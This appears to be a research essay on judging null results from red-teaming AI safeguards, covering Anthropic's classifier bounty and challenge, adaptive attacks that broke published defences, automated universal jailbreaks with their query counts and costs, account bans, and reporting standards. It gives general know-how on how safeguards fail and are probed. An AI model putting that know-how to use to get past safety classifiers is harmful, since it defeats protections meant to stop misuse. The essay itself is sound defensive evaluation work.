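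Evaluators given generous access, such as to a model's internals, may not have enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

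### The conservative comparison

A developer can never reproduce a real adversary exactly, but it can try to give the red team every advantage that the adversary would have. The argument then runs:

1. The red team was at least as well placed as the adversary in every respect that affects the chance of a break.
2. The adversary's chance of finding one is therefore no higher than the red team's.
3. The red team failed, which is evidence that its own chance was low.
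4. The adversary's chance is therefore probably low too.

This is attractive because the developer does not have to predict how an adversary will work, but the bound may be loose. If ten equally well-placed attackers work separately and all fail, each one's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a hundred fail, the limit falls to 3%. The bound also applies to only one adversary at a time, so if fifty adversaries each have a 3% chance, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds.

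*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* relies on the premise that red teamers are individually "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors, competitively resourced, and well-incentivized". To support the claim about resources, the developer states that the red team has at least as much access as a novice would, including information about the system and its safeguards. For example, if the developer plans to publish a description of the safeguards at launch, it has to show the red team that description first.

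Clymer and colleagues also let red teamers use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and try the harmful requests in any order. A novice would need the answers in the order of the task's steps, so could not start with whichever was easiest to get.

The premise is worded more weakly than the argument requires. "On average" leaves room for an unusually able novice, and "competitively resourced" could describe a red team that has more of one resource and less of another. The comparison is only straightforward when the red team at least matches the novices in every respect.

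Suppose red teamers see classifier scores but work for only 16 hours each, while the adversary sees no scores and works for 80 hours. The red team's failure bounds the adversary's success only if the scores make each hour at least five times as productive. The developer could test this by giving scores to a random half of the attackers on a system they can break and comparing how long the two halves take. Without such a test, the developer would be guessing that better feedback makes up for the shorter time.

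Extra feedback can't close some gaps. If a break depends on a tool the red team didn't have, they may never find it, however much feedback they get.

An apparent advantage can misdirect a red team. Many of the bounty's best-scoring reports exploited the grader, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that it was a weaker target than the classifiers. Some of the bounty's hours therefore went into satisfying a grader that no real attacker would face, so the total overstates how much the classifiers were tested.

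### When a better-placed red team succeeds

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a red team that had far more access and faced fewer obstacles than an ordinary attacker. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off account bans and, for some tests, other protections. UK AISI confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

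If this team had found nothing, the result would have been strong evidence that attackers with less access would also fail. Instead, the team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the team's access and expertise, which is probably true. Because the team had these advantages, its findings don't show how soon an ordinary attacker would find the same breaks. A developer who wants to know that would need to test the attacks again under ordinary conditions.

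### How the two Anthropic campaigns compare with real attacks

The bounty and the public challenge gave attackers some advantages over a real adversary and denied them others.

| | Red team | Real attacker | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | Bounty: told which answers passed, then usually one retry. Challenge: automatic grader | Has to try out the instructions | Red team |
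| Knowledge of the safeguards | Bounty: a description of the architecture. Challenge: the published paper | The published paper, which omits some details for security | Red team, or equal |
| Response to attacks | Challenge: classifiers unchanged all week | Developer may investigate and update them | Red team |
| Time | Two months or one week | No deadline | Real attacker |
| Other people's methods | Those known at the time | Also any jailbreak that someone shares or sells later | Real attacker |
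| Tools | Those available at the time; some bounty participants used other language models | Also any that appear later | Real attacker |

Sharma and colleagues rightly call the bounty's feedback conservative, because a typical user lacks the expertise to judge a technical answer.

Anthropic's post on the challenge lists two differences from real attacks, the grader and the unchanged classifiers, and both made the challenge easier. But the differences in the lower half of the table would have made it harder, so neither campaign was conservative overall. The bounty's null result bounds the success of someone working alone for about as long as the participants did, with 2024 methods and tools. It is much weaker evidence about someone who can spend a year or wait for a stranger to post a solution.

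Clymer and colleagues address real attackers' advantages in time and shared methods by continuing the red teaming after release. Their red team has months to search and money to buy jailbreaks, and it looks for new ones online. This should largely remove those advantages, although the developer then has to change its estimate whenever the red team finds something.

### Unchanged safeguards and rapid repairs

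Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, which makes the result easier to interpret because every hour of work tested the same system. If a developer repairs weaknesses during a campaign, the final version may have faced only a few hours of attack.

Rapid repair is also a safeguard, and a developer may want credit for it. It works only if the developer notices the attack, and it matters most when the attacker needs many answers over a long time. Testing it is awkward because a red teamer can collect answers faster than a real attacker could use them. Suppose the developer updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and a red teamer finds a universal jailbreak that gets answers to all 60 test requests in one afternoon. A novice who could use only three answers a day would have had only three before the repair. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the repair every 24 hours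 or after three successful requests, whichever comes first.

If red teamers find no universal jailbreak, the developer has none to repair, so the result provides almost no evidence about rapid repair. When jailbreaks are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each one found and giving each variant to a different red teamer. The developer can then test its repairs without waiting for red teamers to find more jailbreaks independently.

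### Account bans

Many developers also watch for users who repeatedly try to misuse a model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how automated detection and human review can lead the company to suspend an account or, in egregious cases, report the user to the police.

Clymer and colleagues add the time penalty described earlier each time a red teamer would have been banned, instead of actually banning them. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal ways of getting new accounts, which testers cannot try. The developer needs to estimate the penalty only once for a given set of identity checks.

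Suppose each replacement account takes five hours to get. One attacker breaks the system after 40 hours and six would-be bans, so her adjusted time is 70 hours. A more careful attacker takes 60 hours with only one would-be ban, so his adjusted time is 65 hours. Without the penalty, the first attacker's method looks much faster, but in practice it would take slightly longer. The penalty also gives red teamers a reason to be careful, as a real attacker would be.

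The same adjustment makes a null result a little stronger. Suppose attackers find nothing in 3,000 hours, and the same work would have lost a real group 200 accounts. The real group would have needed about 4,000 hours to do it. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one find per 1,333 hours of a real attacker's time, instead of one per 1,000.

Bans do less to stop someone who obtains a finished jailbreak than someone who has to develop one. According to OpenAI, by the end of the UK institute's work, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. A person who copies the finished attack could skip most of that work and might send too few suspicious messages for anyone to notice. The AI developer therefore has to estimate separately how well bans stop people from developing jailbreaks and how well they stop people from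 using finished ones.

A report should state whether account bans were on, off or simulated, and how many attackers would have lost their accounts. If bans were on, it should also state how many hours attackers spent locked out, because they were not testing the classifiers then.

### Why fixed sets of attacks are weak tests

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs against a particular defence and revises when it fails. Developers often use a fixed set of prompts instead, because they can easily run it on every new version and get comparable numbers. But the prompts usually come from attacks on older systems, and the developer may have trained the new defence on similar ones. Running the set more times does not test the defence against attacks outside it.

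Sharma and colleagues chose the fixed set for their chemical-weapons classifiers more carefully than most. They held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from training, including some designed to get past classifiers. No single way of rewriting the prompts got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. The public challenge then produced a universal jailbreak against what may well have been the same system. Holding out some methods tests whether a classifier has only memorised its training examples, but nobody could revise a held-out prompt after the classifier blocked it.

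Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference adaptation can make. They chose 12 published defences of varied design and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. They considered attackers with three kinds of access: a complete view of the model, its outputs with their probabilities, or the outputs alone. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They checked by hand that successful attacks had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

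The original tests of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against one defence, an automated attacker's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when it had full knowledge of how the defence worked.

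Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of cases, people collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search program succeeded 69% of the time. A null result from the program alone would therefore sometimes have been wrong. The comparison is between a large crowd and one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

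These figures do not transfer directly to constitutional classifiers, which were not among the 12 defences. Most of the 12 were meant to stop hidden instructions from hijacking a model, and breaking one did not require a universal jailbreak. The sample also leaves out defences that failed their developers' own tests and were never published, so we cannot tell from it how often fixed attacks catch a bad defence. But most of the 12 gave almost no protection against attackers who adapted, even though fixed attacks had almost never succeeded against them. A developer who reports only a near-zero result on fixed attacks has not yet tested the system against adaptive attackers, which are the kind developers should worry about.

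Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human red teams and tell them the details of every defence. They assume that attackers have ample computing power, which suits a test of whether a defence can fail. A safety case about novices also needs to include how much computing power a break takes, because one that requires a large cluster of processors may be out of a novice's reach, at least until someone publishes the attack.

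### What to report about automated attackers

An automated red team that made a million attempts and found nothing may have run a very hard test or a very easy one. The report should give the name and version of the model or program that generated the attacks and explain whether it could learn from failures. It should also state whether the attacking model had safety training. If such a model refuses to write an attack 60% of the time, 10,000 attempts contain only 4,000 attacks.

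A report should give the number of strategies tried as well as the total number of attempts, because a million attempts could be ten tries at each of 100,000 strategies or 100,000 tries at each of ten. It should also give the computing budget in dollars. An attacker may be able to outspend the red team, and a dollar figure lets readers compare the budget with what a given attacker could afford.

The report should also include the work people put into developing an automated attack. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack, after months of development, had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack used about 660,000 queries costing $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 costing $210 against OpenAI's. Those prices would badly understate the cost to someone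 who had to develop the attack from scratch, but they may be close to the cost for someone who already had the program.

The number of queries may be a greater obstacle than the price. At 1,000 queries a day, sending 660,000 would take nearly two years. A red team running the same program with a limit of 100,000 queries might well have reported a null result.

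## What standards ask for and what a complete report contains

The Common Criteria are an international set of rules for testing security products. To get a smartcard certified under them, a company has to say what level of attacker the card resists, not just that nobody broke it. Laboratories work out that level with a manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which they use to score each attack by how much an attacker needs to carry it out. AI developers have no agreed scale like this, but they have several recent standards for reporting tests.

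### How the Common Criteria rate an attack

The score is called the attack potential. An evaluator gives points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four 13, five 15, six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
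| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A company shares "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals hold "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack requires. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

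If a company claims that its product resists attackers rated High and the laboratory breaks in with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails. At best, it resists attackers rated Moderate. A null result under these rules therefore always includes a specified adversary, which is missing from a claim like "nobody found a universal jailbreak."

The manual works through an attack on a system that protects accounts with a four- to six-digit number. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects runs such as 3456. In the worst case the user picks a four-digit number, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six failures but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. At that rate, the average attack takes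 about 42 hours.

That scores 1 for elapsed time and 0 for expertise, knowledge and equipment. The window of opportunity is harder to score. The manual rates access as easy, which is worth 1 point and brings the total to 2, yet it prints a total of 1. An evaluator could justify a total of 1 by rating access as unlimited, since nobody controls the terminals. But "easy" means less than a day of access, so 42 hours might count as moderate, for a total of 5. The manual also describes its result as below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0.

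None of this changes the verdict, because a product fails at every level if an attack scored at 1, 2 or 5 points succeeds. It would matter near a boundary. Scoring access as moderate instead of easy adds 3 points, which can raise an attack from 19 to 22 and its rating from Moderate to High.

### What one total hides

Suppose a layman with public information and a laptop can break a product after seven months of trying. That attack scores 19. A second product can be broken in a day, but only by several experts who know its most closely guarded design secrets. That attack also scores 19, with 8 points for the experts and 11 for the secrets. The two products get the same rating, though a developer concerned about patient amateurs should worry much more about the first.

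The total also combines the work of finding an attack with the work of repeating it. A jailbreak that takes three months, an expert and some specialised software to find scores 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 points, or High. If the expert posts it online, a layman can use it the same afternoon, which scores 0 points. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the two stages separately, partly because someone may publish a script, but then adds the scores. For a universal jailbreak, it would be better to keep the scores separate, since thousands of people may copy an attack that one person found. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, describes the scaling of attacks as catastrophic.

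GlobalPlatform also notes that evaluators hardly consider multi-part attacks. The manual does warn that vulnerabilities that seem hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together. The bounty's partial jailbreaks are an example, because someone who combined them could have obtained all ten answers.

The manual assigns no points to motivation. It counts motivation as part of attack potential in principle, but explains that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to turn it into a probability of attack. That is a reasonable ground for leaving motivation out of the sum, but a red-team report should still state the prize, because the organiser knows exactly what it was.

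Applying the scale to Anthropic's 2024 bounty takes a lot of judgement. Participants had a description of the safeguards (3 points, if that counts as restricted), ready access and ordinary equipment (0 for each). Their expertise ran from proficient (3) to expert (6). Elapsed time could mean the bounty's two months (7) or the roughly 26 hours that the average participant worked (1). The total ranges from 7 to 16, so the null result might cover only Basic attackers or extend to some Moderate ones. According to the manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. AI developers could use the five factors now, but they should report each one separately until somebody has calibrated a total against real jailbreaks.

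### What the AI standards cover

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 review of red-teaming exercises with a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the model version and its existing guardrails, the criteria for success, the team's make-up, incentives, access and computing power, and the resources it uses. The answers would give readers most of what they need to weigh a null result, but no developer had to provide them.

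The UK AI Security Institute has since proposed a five-step process in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards in the planned system.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-team results, and have third parties collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

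The first step is the most useful for null results, because a developer that has named its attackers in advance can't quietly pick weaker ones after the test. The institute leaves how to conduct red teaming to a longer paper of best practices and offers a template of questions for developers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more force. Its safety chapter is for companies whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for such models apply from August 2025, and enforcement starts a year later.

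Signatories must test their models with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts, or the model is already proven as safe as another. The second exception makes old null results more important, because a company might rely on them to skip a new test.

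*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a 28-item checklist drawn up with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. A benchmark has no attackers, so STREAM has no items on their skill or pay. It is stronger than the other standards on grading, and asks developers to report how they wrote the grading criteria and, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones. It also asks them to report what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that in advance.

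The table marks what each document asks for. Only the EU code can require anything, and only of its signatories.

| Item | 2024 question list | UK five steps | EU code | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and active safeguards | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| What counts as success | Recommended | Recommended, as a requirement for the safeguards | Required, as a limit on acceptable risk | Recommended |
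| Effort | Recommended | No specific item | Partly: 20 business days for most evaluations | Partly: number of test runs |
| Attackers' expertise | Recommended | Partly: use of third parties | Required of outside evaluators | Omitted |
| Incentives | Recommended | No specific item | Partly: evaluators must be independent | Omitted |
| Access and tools | Recommended | No specific item | Required | Partly: how testers drew out the model's abilities |
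| Retesting | Partly: checks on repairs | Recommended | Required | Partly: forecasts of near-term results |

The public may see much less than this. Under the EU code, companies give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, unredacted access to their safety frameworks and report to it on what they have done. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the code requires summaries for everyone else, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. In such a summary, a company could truthfully write only that "expert red teaming found no universal jailbreak".

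### What model reports leave out

Developers usually publish safety tests in a model report, or system card, released with the model. McCaslin and colleagues find that these reports frequently omit basic details of method. Readers often can't tell why a model did badly on a dangerous task. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or the safeguards may have blocked the answers without anyone trying hard to get past them. These explanations have very different implications for safety.

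McCaslin and colleagues also criticise reporting results only for the model with its safeguards switched on. Those results make the model look less dangerous than it would be after somebody found a jailbreak. A developer that relies on safeguards should therefore publish both what the model can do without them and how hard they were to get past.

Even careful reports can mislead readers who compare them. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a public set of laboratory questions but replaced the multiple-choice format with open answers to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can improve a test, provided the developer documents the change. Changes between red-team campaigns can mislead readers in the same way. If a developer replaces a few of the target questions, it may have removed the one that nobody could answer.

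In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' reporting with the EU code. In one entry, it notes flexible limits on computing in cyber tests, and weapons tests that gave the model five attempts at a question. Such details help readers judge how hard the testers pushed the model's abilities, but readers still need a separate account of how testers attacked the safeguards.

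Outsiders can check whether a report includes required details, such as the model's version number, without the developer's cooperation and without agreeing on how safe the model is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, item by item.

### A break that became "zero"

HackerOne, which ran Anthropic's public challenge, also sells red teaming. Its product page, *H1 AI Red Teaming*, carries a quotation credited to Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. It gives the challenge's totals of more than 300,000 interactions and 3,700 hours, and continues: "The result: zero universal jailbreaks."

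That is wrong, because Sharma and colleagues reported one universal jailbreak from the challenge and named the two people who found it. HackerOne said the same in its own account of the challenge and quoted one of the winners. Another HackerOne sales document, the *AI Red Teaming Solution Brief*, quotes the same Anthropic team on the challenge and gives the totals without the "zero".

There are two likely explanations. Somebody may have combined the bounty's result with the challenge's figures, an easy mistake because both campaigns lasted thousands of hours and tested "constitutional classifiers". Or the statement may once have been true, since it matches what Jan Leike of Anthropic announced when the challenge had a day left. If the quotation comes from that announcement, it was out of date within a week.

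A date and the name of the campaign would have guarded against either mistake. The error is also odd for a company that sells red teaming, since finding the jailbreak was better advertising for its services.

### Campaigns that readers never hear about

An accurate report on one campaign can still mislead if the developer ran others. Suppose each campaign has a 60% chance of finding a break if one exists, and a reader initially puts the chance of a break at 50%. If the developer ran only one campaign and it found nothing, the reader should lower that estimate to about 29%. If the developer ran five and would have published any null result among them, there is a 92% chance that at least one would find nothing even if a break exists, so the reader should lower the estimate only to 48%. The published report, including the hours of effort, could be identical in both cases.

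Readers need to know how many campaigns there were, but developers seldom tell them. The announcement by Sharma and colleagues gives no results for the three outside teams that attacked other prototypes. The omission may be innocent, since early prototypes are supposed to break. Anthropic also occasionally runs targeted programmes within its standing bounty to test classifiers it hopes to launch. If it announced that one of these had found nothing, readers could better judge that result if they also had the results of the others. A developer that repairs each break and restarts the count should also list the earlier runs, which version each tested, and what each found.

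Medicine has dealt with selective reporting for longer, and with higher stakes. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. They point to reporting guidelines for clinical trials, and to social scientists who register their analysis before they see the results. A red-team organiser could similarly file a short notice with an outside body before each campaign, giving the target, the success criterion, the closing date and the number of attackers invited. Outsiders could then see if a campaign had started but its results were never reported.

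None of the four documents in the table clearly requires a developer to publish a list of all its campaigns. This is probably their most serious omission for null results, because a developer could choose which campaign to report and still answer every other question honestly.

### When a null result expires

A null result describes a system on particular dates, and both the system and the attackers keep changing. Sharma and colleagues count it as a strength that they can quickly adapt the rules behind their classifiers to cover new attacks. This is an advantage for safety, but after each update the old result describes an earlier version of the system. GlobalPlatform contrasts smartcards, which are often impossible to update, with connected devices, which regularly receive patches.

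New attack methods can make a null result out of date even if the system hasn't changed. The automated attack that UK AISI described in February 2026 took months to develop, and nobody in the 2024 bounty had it. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that someone publishes a method that beats a given safeguard. The chance of this happening within a year is then 46%. A strong campaign might have lowered a reader's estimate that a break is within reach from 50% to 9%, but after a year with no further testing, the estimate should be back at about 51%. The 5% is invented, and the real figure could be much lower for a well-defended system, but a developer that cites a year-old null result is assuming some figure and should state it.

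In product certification, under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should repeat their search of public databases of known vulnerabilities if they last searched 30 or more days before the final report is settled. An AI developer could similarly try every newly published family of jailbreaks on its system before repeating an old claim. This would catch the breaks that an attacker could copy, though it wouldn't replace a new campaign.

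Signatories to the EU code must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. The code's examples of such reasons include a serious incident with a similar model and safeguards that have become materially less effective. A null result could carry the same conditions for reassessment. If an outsider breaks one classifier in a family, the developer should withdraw or retest its claims about the others. UK AISI similarly says that developers will likely need to adapt safety cases when somebody discovers a clever jailbreak.

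The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security has also required evaluators to report some known weaknesses that do not count as failures. For a product that claims to resist only Basic attackers, these include any known weakness that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. The equivalent for a chatbot is a near miss, such as an attack that got it to answer eight questions out of ten. Near misses are the best guide to where the next break will come from, so they also help a reader judge how long the null result is likely to last.

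### A minimum report

The table below, which would fit on one page, lists what a report on any null result should contain, filled in for Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers bounty. "Partial" means Anthropic published some of the information needed for that field.

| Field | The 2024 bounty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and adversary | Resists universal jailbreaks; novices are the main concern, with no limit set on their time or money | Partial |
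| System and safeguards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) with prototype input and output classifiers; refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Published |
| Faults and changes during the campaign | A fault let through up to 128 extra tokens; date of repair not given | Partial |
| Success criterion | One strategy, ten questions, at least half an unguarded model's detail | Published |
| Grader and its errors | Method and examples of poor grades; no rate for wrongly failed answers | Partial |
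| Near misses | 85 reports analysed; nine answered more than six questions, none answered ten | Published |
| Total effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | Published |
| Hours per person | Not given | Missing |
| Attackers | 183 active of 405 invited; backgrounds given for the invited group only | Partial |
| Approaches tried | Techniques listed, without the number of people who tried each | Partial |
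| Control system | None reported | Missing |
| Pay and other stakes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 in all | Published |
| Access, tools and feedback | Description of the safeguards; told which answers passed; usually one retry | Published |
| Dates and duration | Two months, announced in August 2024 | Published |
| Other campaigns | Three outside teams attacked other prototypes; no results given | Partial |
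| Expiry | No review date or list of changes that would end the claim | Missing |

Anthropic published seven of the 16 fields in full, six in part, and three not at all. That is good for a 2024 campaign, since none of the three newer standards existed then. HackerOne's quotation gives only one field, total effort, and misstates the outcome.

Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. Anthropic already had the hours per person and could have stated an expiry rule in one sentence. A control would have meant more work for the attackers, but an organiser who cannot run one can still write "none" in the control field.

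The expiry field matters less for this bounty than for most, since the prototype was too strict to deploy. For a system that customers use, readers may need this field most. A report on a campaign against a live product would also need a row for account bans.

A developer could fill in all 16 fields and still have run a poor campaign. McCaslin and colleagues likewise note that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the tests. But a poor campaign is much easier to recognise when the report states, for example, that the campaign had six hours per person, a $500 prize and no control.

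### Does disclosure help attackers?

Much of the table does not help an attacker write a jailbreak, including the number of participants (183), the hours they worked (4,720) and the top payment ($15,000). Anthropic went further after its public challenge and named the general kinds of strategy that had worked best.

A few fields do carry a risk of helping attackers. The most valuable information about coverage is what the red team did not try, and attackers can use it too. If a developer reports testing the safeguards only in English, the next attacker may well start with another language. Someone might also use a detailed account of a near miss to complete the attack. A published rate of discovery could encourage people to try by showing that a break is achievable.

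Tiered disclosure deals with most of this. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. UK AISI similarly proposes that developers show their full justification to relevant third parties, and says they might post a redacted version for everyone else. In a red-team report, the public tier could include all 16 fields at the level of detail in the table. Evaluators would also get the transcripts, the classifier thresholds, full details of the near misses and the list of approaches nobody tried.

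How much the reader gains depends on what the third party will publicly confirm. "Independent experts reviewed our testing" adds very little. A more useful statement would be, "We saw the records of all four campaigns against this version. Two found universal jailbreaks, and the developer repaired both before the last campaign began." This doesn't reveal how the jailbreaks worked, and it settles whether there were unpublished campaigns.

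This arrangement has weaknesses. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access to the next model may hesitate to write an unfavourable statement about the current one. Few organisations can judge this kind of work, and they may not have time to read the records of every campaign. Readers also have to trust a summary of evidence they can't see. They would still be better informed than they are now, when they often have only the developer's own statement.

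Developers can also withhold details to protect their reputation rather than the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing. A simple test is whether the detail would help someone attack the system. The wording of an attack that nearly worked would help, but there is no safety reason to hide how many campaigns found a break before one found none, at least once the developer has repaired those breaks.

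### Does it cost too much?

Developers write model reports quickly, on commercial schedules, and every new field takes time to fill in. But a campaign's organiser already has most of the information in the table, because it chose the target, wrote the rules, and recruited and paid the attackers. Anthropic spent almost $3,000 on the survey it used to estimate the bounty's hours, about 3% of what it paid participants. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for STREAM, and argue that a common standard can save work because it settles what is essential to report.

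Unlike the other items, controls are expensive. If 20 people each spent 30 hours on a control system at $100 an hour, it would cost $60,000, nearly two thirds of Anthropic's total payments for the bounty. That is a lot for a small company testing a customer-service chatbot, but probably not much for a large developer whose safety case depends on the result. For documentation in general, the EU code matches the level of detail to the risk and sets simpler rules for smaller companies. It also lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so they need not repeat everything for each release.

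Developers may mind the embarrassment of detailed reporting more than its other drawbacks. Anthropic published enough about its bounty for outsiders to find the gaps, while a one-sentence report would have given critics almost nothing to work with. As long as reporting is voluntary, the more open developer will often look worse. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the same fields from everyone. Until they do, readers can treat an empty field as bad news, for example by assuming that the attackers didn't work long if a report omits how long they worked.
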